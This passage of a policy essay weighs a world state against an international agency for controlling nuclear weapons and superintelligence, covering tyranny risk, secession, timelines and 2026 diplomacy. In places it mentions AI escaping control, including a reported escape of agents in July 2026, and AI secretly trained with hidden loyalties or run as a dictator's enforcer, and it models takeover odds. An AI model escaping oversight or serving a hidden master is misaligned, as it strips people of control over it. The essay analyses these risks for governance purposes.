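This objection is serious for a world state with broad powers over education, religion or family law, but much weaker for an institution that controls only plutonium or AI chips, which has no reason to regulate what language children learn at school. Even an institution with a narrow mandate, though, could override something a people values highly. Bostrom imagines a country that refuses to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects privacy, and that country would have to change its constitution.

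Diversity among countries is also useful because they can learn from one another's mistakes. Bostrom worries that if a harmful ideology or a special interest group captured a world government, the new rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Nobody could then point to a country that did things better.

### A tyranny with no outside

Bostrom calls this danger a single point of failure. Suppose any government has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny this century. The average person faces the same 10% chance whether the world has ten equal states or one. But the chance that everyone lives under tyranny is one in ten with a single world state, and one in ten billion with ten states whose fates are independent. Tyrannies spread by conquest and imitation, so the real chance for separate states is much higher than one in ten billion, but some countries have always escaped.

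Bryan Caplan, an American economist, thinks those countries are the main reason totalitarian governments have not lasted. A totalitarian government tries to make the whole population completely subservient to the state. In extracts from a book chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years before its enemies defeated it. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's death. Caplan asks whether such governments are bound to be short-lived or whether the world has just been lucky.

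He argues that a totalitarian government lasts only if each generation of leaders hands power to people who still believe in the system. While freer countries exist, the government has to let its future leaders learn from them or it will fall behind, and what those leaders see abroad weakens their belief. A totalitarian world state would not have this problem. It would also have no foreign army to fear and no neighbour to take in its refugees. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, but under a world state they would have had nowhere to go. An essay for the Cato Institute warns of "a global tyranny from which there may be no escape".

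AI could make such a government last even longer. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that a dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and the police and tell it to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death. Software that corrects copying errors could keep those goals from changing. Autonomous weapons would also replace soldiers, who have sometimes refused to fire on their own people.

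Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. In a longer extract that 80,000 Hours quotes, he lowers the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and raises it to 25% if only one is left. On Econlib (2008), he warned people who want to unite the world against catastrophe that "unification itself is the greater threat", though he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

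The cases in which only one country is left include those in which a totalitarian empire has conquered all the others, so Caplan's estimates don't show that founding a world government would add 25 percentage points to the risk. A federation that democracies formed by consent should be less dangerous than such an empire, but his estimates don't show by how much.

### Secession and the return of the bomb

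A world state might also fail to hold together. The political theorist Luis Cabrera warned that if states united quickly out of fear of nuclear war, widespread conflict over secession might make the cure "worse than the disease". In *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?*, Pavković (2015) examines four ways of dealing with a member that wants to leave and finds a gap in each.

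- Allow it. Yunker's federation would let members leave freely and keep their own forces, including nuclear weapons. It would therefore have no need to fight them, but the nuclear danger would remain.
- Overrule it. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a Global Safety Authority that could use lethal force to disarm states, because the right to live matters more than sovereignty. Even if that is morally right, the attempt could start a nuclear war. Etzioni exempted Russia and the United States from such force for practical reasons.
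- Deter it. Deudney's recessed deterrent, an idea he took from the writer Jonathan Schell, would leave a rebel with no lasting advantage. But a country about to lose a conventional war might rebuild its nuclear weapons anyway. Pavković gives Israel as an example of a country whose leaders might use them to avoid defeat.
- Make it a crime. Wendt's world state would treat secession as one and suppress it. Pavković replies that a group under attack by the state may fight back whatever the law says, even if its members once thought of themselves as citizens of the world.

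How much this matters depends on how often provinces rebel. Suppose 30 provinces could build a bomb, and each has a 0.1% chance of trying to secede in any year. The chance that at least one tries within a century is 95%. If one attempt in twenty led to nuclear war, the chance of such a war over the century would be about 14%. That is far lower than the 63% chance from a yearly risk of 1% under anarchy, but higher than the 10% chance from a yearly risk of 0.1%.

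### Comparing the two dangers

Let a be the chance of catastrophe over the next century without the institution, and b the chance with it. Let t be the chance of permanent tyranny that the institution adds. Let v be the harm of that tyranny divided by the harm of the catastrophe, so v is 0.5 if the tyranny is half as bad and more than 1 if it is worse.

If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is a without the institution and b + t × v with it. The institution is therefore worth having if

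a − b > t × v

The figures in this table are invented.

| Case | a | b | t | v | Benefit (a − b) | Cost (t × v) | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World state; anarchy is dangerous | 20% | 5% | 5% | 1 | 15 points | 5 points | Yes |
| World state; anarchy is fairly safe | 4% | 1% | 5% | 1 | 3 points | 5 points | No |
| World state; anarchy is dangerous, but tyranny is four times as bad as the catastrophe | 20% | 5% | 5% | 4 | 15 points | 20 points | No |
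| Institution limited to one technology, with the same dangers | 20% | 12% | 0.5% | 4 | 8 points | 2 points | Yes |

Two people can agree about the risk of tyranny and still disagree about a world state because they disagree about how dangerous anarchy is. A limited institution reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a world state does, but it can be the better choice if it adds very little risk of tyranny.

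The value of v depends on which catastrophe the institution prevents. Humanity could recover from a war that killed 15% of the population, so a tyranny lasting thousands of years might be many times worse. If the catastrophe is extinction, many people would put v below 1, because people under a tyranny are at least alive. 80,000 Hours thinks such a tyranny could be as bad as extinction or worse. On most views, though, a world state that prevents extinction would justify a higher risk of tyranny than one that prevents nuclear war.

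Nobody can measure t, the yearly risk that a world-level institution would become a tyranny. No such institution has ever existed, and every totalitarian government on record had rivals. The risk would also depend on surveillance and weapons that nobody has built yet, and on whether states united by consent or by force. Even a century without tyranny under a world state would be statistically compatible with a yearly risk as high as 3%, and by then no country would have the right to leave.

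A rough estimate from 80,000 Hours shows how sensitive the answer is. It gives a 25% chance over the next century that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries to use it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives about 0.3%. The 5% is low partly because other countries would resist. If a world-level institution removed that resistance and raised the 5% to 50%, the total would be about 3.1%, making t about 2.8 percentage points. If anarchy were fairly safe, as in the table, and v were 1, the institution would barely be worth having, because its benefit of 3 points is only slightly larger than t.

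### The threat from existing powers

Defenders of world government point out that the present system threatens liberty too. When the United Nations was founded, the legal theorist Hans Kelsen wrote that the veto put the five permanent members above the organization's law and gave the organization "the mark of an autocratic regime". 80,000 Hours thinks totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the distant future if a dictator becomes impossible to remove in one of today's great powers. A country with far better AI than anyone else might then dominate the rest.

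So t could even be negative. An institution that prevented any country from gaining such a lead would remove one route to world tyranny while opening another. Bostrom similarly argues that a surveillance system carefully designed by well-meaning people in calm times might prevent frightened governments from building a more dangerous one in a crisis. He adds that the protection might be worth it even if the system did increase the risk of totalitarianism.

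Neither argument shows that the overall risk would fall. A dictator in one great power would still face other great powers, whereas someone who captured a world state would not.

### Limits, divided powers and exit

Yunker concedes that the world state many federalists wanted after 1945 would carry an unacceptable risk of totalitarian tyranny. Their 1947 declaration at Montreux called for countries to give up all weapons beyond what their own police needed. Two leading planners, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, thought the world police could not be strong enough if countries kept even a tenth of their 1960 armaments. Yunker instead proposes a much weaker federation whose members keep their armies and may leave.

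A union that members can lawfully leave is much less likely to become a tyranny, but it is an agency, and it could not stop a great power from keeping its bombs, because the features that protect members from the centre also protect a member that breaks the rules. Limiting what an institution may rule on does not solve the problem either. Craig's world state could have a constitution that allowed it only to prevent war, but if it held all the weapons, nobody could make it obey the constitution.

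Designers could divide the central power. Cabrera would spread armed forces among the world's regions, with perhaps a smaller global force for crises. Bostrom's surveillance system would need several parties' permission to operate and would show each official only the information they need. Deudney's nuclear union also relies on divided authority.

Such divisions make both abuse and legitimate action harder. Suppose five bodies must all approve any use of force, and each has a 20% chance of falling under a would-be tyrant's control. The chance that all five fall is 0.03%. But if each body also wrongly refuses one justified request in ten, all five will approve only 59% of justified requests. If three approvals are enough, the institution will act on 99% of justified requests, but the chance that a tyrant controls enough bodies rises to about 6%. These figures assume that the bodies fail independently.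 If one party or superpower appoints the members of all five, the chance of capture could rise to nearly 20%.

A partial right of exit may be the best compromise. A country could leave the institution's courts, budget and common projects but would still have to obey the ban on the dangerous technology. The institution would then have less control over the country's ordinary life. But a country that left because it thought the inspectors were abusing their power would still have to admit them.

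### Could a world democracy last?

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt called world government "a forbidding nightmare of tyranny". Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, has tried to test this prediction with data. The world government he has in mind is a democratic federation that would leave most decisions to countries and smaller units and share the use of force with them.

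*A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think* (2025) reports that democracy in an imaginary country with the characteristics of the whole world would be about as likely to survive as in the average country that has been democratic at some time since 1900. The paper bases this on models that estimate how long democracy survives under different conditions. It builds them with lasso, a machine-learning method that keeps the variables that best help a model make predictions. The data cover most of the world's countries over 120 years, including their wealth, inequality, religions, languages and ethnic groups.

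This is good evidence against the idea that the world is too diverse or unequal for a democratic government to last. It is much weaker evidence about lasting tyranny. Caplan worries about what happens when a government has no foreign rivals and its citizens have nowhere to emigrate, but every country in the data had neighbours.

The comparison with national democracies is also only partly reassuring, because a failed national democracy can be restored from outside. Germany lost its democracy in 1933 and regained it in the west only after foreign armies had defeated the Nazi government. If a world democracy failed as often as national ones do, it would need a way to recover without such help. The test also assumes that the world state is already democratic, although about half of today's countries are autocracies, according to figures that 80,000 Hours cites. Koenig-Archibugi would require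 free elections for each country's representatives, but many autocratic governments would have strong reasons to refuse.

### Do agencies escape the objection?

An ordinary inspecting agency avoids most of the risk of tyranny. The International Atomic Energy Agency could not become a tyranny even if its director general wanted it to, because it has no army and its members can leave. AI could weaken these protections, even if the treaty formally created only an agency.

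A joint laboratory with the world's only superintelligence is the clearest case of an institution that could be worse than the danger it controls. Its members might have the right to withdraw, but a country that left would have no comparable AI of its own. 80,000 Hours suggests that advanced AI could make the country that controlled it more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Whoever controlled the laboratory could have the same advantage. The host government might seize it, a majority of its members might use it against the others, or its managers might secretly train the AI to obey only them. The atomic authority that the United States proposed in 1946 would also have been dangerous in the wrong hands, but its reactors could not have run an army or a police force, as a superintelligence might.

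Replacing several laboratories with one would also remove the rivals that might stop a takeover. Suppose the leaders of each of three laboratories have a 3% chance of trying to take over the world, and the other two laboratories stop 90% of attempts. The chance of a successful takeover is about 0.9%. If there is only one laboratory, with the same 3% chance of an attempt but an 80% chance that an attempt succeeds, the chance of a successful takeover is 2.4%, which is 1.5 percentage points higher. If ending the race also cut the chance of an AI accident from 10% to 4%, the single laboratory would be worth having unless a takeover were more than four times as bad as the accident.

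The members could reduce the danger by requiring several governments to consent before anyone used the AI for a new purpose, much as Bostrom suggests for surveillance. They could also let outside experts check the AI for hidden loyalties. But the governments would need a lock that neither the host's soldiers nor the AI could break, and that each government could check.

Monitoring is a smaller danger, at least at first. Inspectors who count chips in large data centres learn a lot about a few companies and very little about private citizens, unlike in Bostrom's scenario, where everyone wears a camera around their neck. Restrictions on research carry more risk, because national governments would do much of the watching, and the agency might have no power to stop a government that used the treaty as an excuse to track its critics. If dangerous AI came to need fewer chips, inspectors would also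 have to check smaller and smaller computers. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that shared monitoring could keep dictators from getting dangerous AI but could also help create an oppressive world government, and is not sure how to weigh the two.

An agency could also let two or three countries rule the others. This could happen under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, which gives the United States and China joint control and threatens violators with force. The two powers would watch each other closely and most of life would lie outside the agreement, so it would not be a world tyranny. But nearly 200 countries would live under rules they could not change, and if the two powers began to cooperate against everyone else, the others would have no AI of their own to resist with. The institute's earlier draft, which has no vetoes, would reduce this danger but make it harder to persuade the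 United States and China to join.

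## Could either be created in time?

Each year that governments delay creating an institution to control nuclear weapons adds a little more risk. With superintelligence, they may face something closer to a deadline, because once one country has it, the others may no longer be able to impose any control.

### Rousseau, Niebuhr and the founding of a federation

In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French writer, proposed that the princes of Europe form a permanent alliance. A congress would settle their disputes, and if one prince defied it, the rest would fight him at shared expense. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the plan entirely rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that if the federation existed "for a single day" it would last forever, because rulers would see how much they gained from it. But he did not expect them to start it voluntarily. He thought creating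 it would take a revolution, which might "do more harm in the moment than it would guard against for ages".

One later case suggests he was too pessimistic. In May 1950 France proposed putting French and West German coal and steel, the raw materials of their wars, under a common authority. Six countries signed the treaty within a year, and the authority began work in 1952. However, all six had just been through a ruinous war and relied on American protection, unlike the United States and China today.

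The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made a related objection in his 1949 essay *The Illusion of World Government*. He argued that a government cannot create the community it needs by decree, because laws and police can do little to unite people who are unwilling to live together. He also doubted that the atomic bomb would unite them. Peoples had often joined together against a common enemy, but he knew of none that had done so because they feared one another, as Craig's world state would require.

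Governments have done more to create communities than Niebuhr allowed. An official French report of 1794 estimated that only about three million people, in a country of some 28 million, spoke French well. Schools, conscription and railways took about a century to turn the population into a nation. Niebuhr's argument is therefore better evidence that a world state would form slowly than that it is impossible.

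In 2003, Wendt guessed that a world state would take 100 to 200 years, which puts it between 2103 and 2203. Forecasts for AI are much shorter. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published the same year, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Neither forecast is strictly for superintelligence, but even if superintelligence came decades after 2040, Wendt's world state would probably be too late.

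### How long nuclear control took

An agency doesn't need as strong a common community as a world state does, but the nuclear agency and its treaties still took decades to create. The last column of this table applies the same intervals to AI, treating the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as the equivalent of the first atomic test.

| Step | Date | Years after the first bomb | States that had tested a bomb | Same interval after July 2026 |
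|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower proposes an agency | December 1953 | 8 | 3 | 2034 |
| The IAEA's statute takes effect | July 1957 | 12 | 3 | 2038 |
| The Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | March 1970 | 25 | 5 | 2051 |
| The IAEA adopts the Additional Protocol | May 1997 | 52 | 6 | 2078 |

Most of this delay came from governments that did not want to be bound, and they moved much faster when they agreed. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the treaty banning most nuclear tests in under two weeks in July 1963, after years of argument about inspections. In 1991 the first inspectors left for Iraq six weeks after the Security Council ordered Iraq to accept them, but Iraq had just lost a war. The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989, less than four years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer.

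In a simple model, superintelligence has the same chance p of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived before. An institution that takes T years to create then has a (1 − p)^T chance of coming first, which falls with each year of delay. If p is 15%, there is an even chance that superintelligence arrives by about early 2031. If p is 5%, there is an even chance that it arrives by 2040.

| Time needed to create the institution | Chance it comes first if p is 15% | Chance it comes first if p is 5% |
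|---|---|---|
| 4 years, like the Montreal Protocol | 52% | 81% |
| 12 years, like the IAEA | 14% | 54% |
| 25 years, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2% | 28% |
| 100 years, Wendt's shorter guess | Practically none | 0.6% |

A quick, weak agreement could improve the odds of a stronger one being created in time. If the United States and China immediately slowed AI enough to cut p from 15% to 7.5%, an agency that took 12 years to create would have a 39% chance of coming first, instead of 14%. This is a good reason to seek a modest slowdown now, even for people who think it would not be enough in the long run.

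### What governments had agreed by the end of 2026

In 2025 and 2026, neither the United Nations nor the US–China talks gave an international body the power to inspect a data centre or forbid a training run.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One, the scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs, publishes annual reports and shorter briefs covering only non-military AI, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum where governments exchange views. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 163 countries sent delegations to the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026. The next is in New York in May 2027. Tony Oweke, who helped to create both bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that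 governments can review them, and perhaps strengthen them, only in 2027 or 2028.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. President Trump said in his speech that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

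The Security Council met to discuss AI the next day. The French foreign minister said the world must regulate AI "just as with the atom back then" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Britain promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The Council did not impose any obligations.

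In 2023, Sam Altman proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. His requests to the UN Security Council were more modest: common standards for measuring AI's abilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing warnings, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei also asked for ways to verify that states were keeping their commitments. Bengio went furthest and called for frontier AI to be licensed, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. A licensing authority could forbid a dangerous project, but only if it had power over both the company and its government.

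The most explicit call to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons came from Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat and one of eight candidates to succeed António Guterres as Secretary-General. She said the United States and China had to agree on AI's future. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) adds that she made no commitment to change which five countries hold a veto. Nuclear regulation lets those five keep their weapons, so an exact copy for AI would let the United States and China keep their most powerful systems while other countries accepted inspectors.

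At a summit in Barbados in November, Guterres called for a framework within a year. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said of the proposal beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that countries would use it to build their own safety systems. The proposal includes independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), but Guterres did not say who would have to admit the evaluators. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to adopt the framework.

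The US–China talks produced a firmer but very narrow result, a deal on AI incidents reached in September. Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". A post from China's state broadcaster said that, for talks to happen, the two sides must separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States must show that any rules also bind its own companies. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested starting with an emergency line, a shared definition of a security threat and a working group on slowing AI. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

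| Initiative | What it provides | Power to inspect? | Power to forbid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Reports on the evidence | No | No |
| Global Dialogue | Discussion among governments | No | No |
| Security Council meeting, September 2026 | Briefings and statements | None created | None created |
| Guterres's framework | Proposed common safety measures and testing | Undecided | No |
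| US–China deal | Cooperation on AI incidents | No | No |

### Why governments hesitate

The United States has sometimes led the UN's work on AI. Under President Biden, it sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on AI and convened a Security Council meeting in December 2024, which Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists as the Council's second formal meeting on the subject. The Trump administration still attends such meetings but opposes giving an international body any authority. Oweke calls persuading Washington to back the UN "an extremely uphill task".

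Trump says the United States is ahead of China in AI "by a lot" and intends to stay there. In 1946 the United States had more reason to offer international control, because its experts expected its atomic monopoly to end within 5 to 20 years. Washington might become more willing if it expected China to catch up, or feared that it could not control its own companies' systems. The administration has already changed course once. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration created an unpublished licensing system for American frontier models within a few months, despite its dislike of regulation.

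Many other governments care more about getting AI than about limiting it. Participants in Barbados asked for shared regional pools of AI chips, and the summit closed with an appeal for investment in poorer countries' AI capacity, according to Xinhua. Poorer countries need this investment. Gill said high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer incidents, while low-income countries have six.

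Wider access and control can go together. The nuclear agency won members partly by offering them civilian technology. Regional pools of chips might help inspectors, since a few large shared sites are easier to watch than many small ones. But offering access to chips in exchange for oversight would at first have little influence on the United States and China, the states that matter most, because they already have chips.

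The unequal status of states is harder to resolve through negotiation. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely because it considered the special status of the five recognised nuclear powers discriminatory. An AI treaty that froze development would similarly favour whoever was ahead when it was signed. China would suspect that the treaty was meant to keep it in second place, and countries with no advanced AI would be giving up the chance to build their own. As AI gets cheaper, more of those countries could build it, so their consent will matter more the longer a treaty is delayed.

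### Three routes to an agreement

A deal between the United States and China would probably be the quickest to make, because only two governments have to agree. Other countries might then join. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the test ban in August 1963, and about a hundred states had signed by the time it took effect that October. Most of them had no bombs to test, so they gave up very little by joining. France and China, which were still developing their arsenals, refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. An AI agreement might spread in the same way, with states that have AI ambitions of their own joining more slowly than those with nothing to give up.

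A club of willing countries could start without the United States or China. By November 2026, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier models. Eighteen heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, another appeal for AI security, and French President Emmanuel Macron wanted to make market access conditional on accepting its principles. That condition could influence American and Chinese companies, which want European customers. It would have much less effect on a secret government project, and the United States might retaliate against a club that excluded its companies.

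A treaty negotiated by all UN members would have the most legitimacy, but it would probably be the slowest to create. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and has still not taken effect, because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014. In November 2026, Guterres was still asking governments to start negotiating a binding agreement, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

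A disaster could speed up any of these routes. Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communications link and signed the partial test ban. The hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 helped bring about the Security Council's September meeting, but it did not lead to inspections. The hack hurt few people, so a more damaging incident might achieve more.

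Relying on a disaster is still a poor plan. A government might blame its rival and race harder, and if the disaster were a superintelligence that had escaped control, there might be no time to negotiate afterwards. Governments can prepare by agreeing on a draft and training inspectors, so that they could act within weeks, as they did in Iraq.

All three routes lead most naturally to an international agency. A world-level institution would also require the great powers to give up the right to leave, and there is no sign in the diplomacy of 2026 that they would.

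A world government might be created without countries' consent. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have ruled out uniting the world by conquest, but a country with superintelligence might be able to disarm all the others, which would make conquest possible again. A world government could therefore arrive much sooner than Wendt expects, but as one country's rule over the rest. An international agency might stop any country from gaining that kind of lead, so people who want a world-level institution based on consent have their own reason to want an agency in the meantime.

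### A step or a substitute?

An agency might grow into something stronger. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reads Kant's loose league of states as "a transitional stage en route to a world republic". Rousseau's remark about a single day also suggests that governments that had experienced a little common authority might accept more. The European coal and steel authority of 1952 was followed by a common market, a common currency and a parliament. An AI agency would also build up resources that a stronger institution could use, such as a register of chips and experienced inspectors.

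But an agency might reduce the pressure for anything stronger. Governments that feel safer have less reason to give up sovereignty, and people who work for the existing system may defend it, as Craig and Ruzicka say of the network around nonproliferation. The nuclear record mostly supports this view. In nearly seventy years, the IAEA has gained stronger tools for inspecting states without nuclear weapons but hardly any power over those that have them.

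Even so, an agency would be a bad substitute only if it displaced a world-level institution that governments would otherwise create soon. If Wendt's estimate is roughly right, refusing an agency now would leave the world with neither for several generations. For AI, that delay probably matters more than any loss of pressure to create a world state. For nuclear weapons, where the danger has no deadline, Craig has a stronger case that partial safety could lead governments to put off a permanent solution indefinitely.

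The founders of an AI agency could keep some of the pressure on its members by giving its treaty an expiry date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to renew it. In 1995 the states without nuclear weapons could have insisted on a short extension and demanded disarmament before the next one. Instead, they agreed to extend it permanently in return for promises that included a complete ban on nuclear tests and work towards a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Neither the ban nor the nuclear-free zone is in force today, and those states can no longer use the treaty's expiry to press for them.
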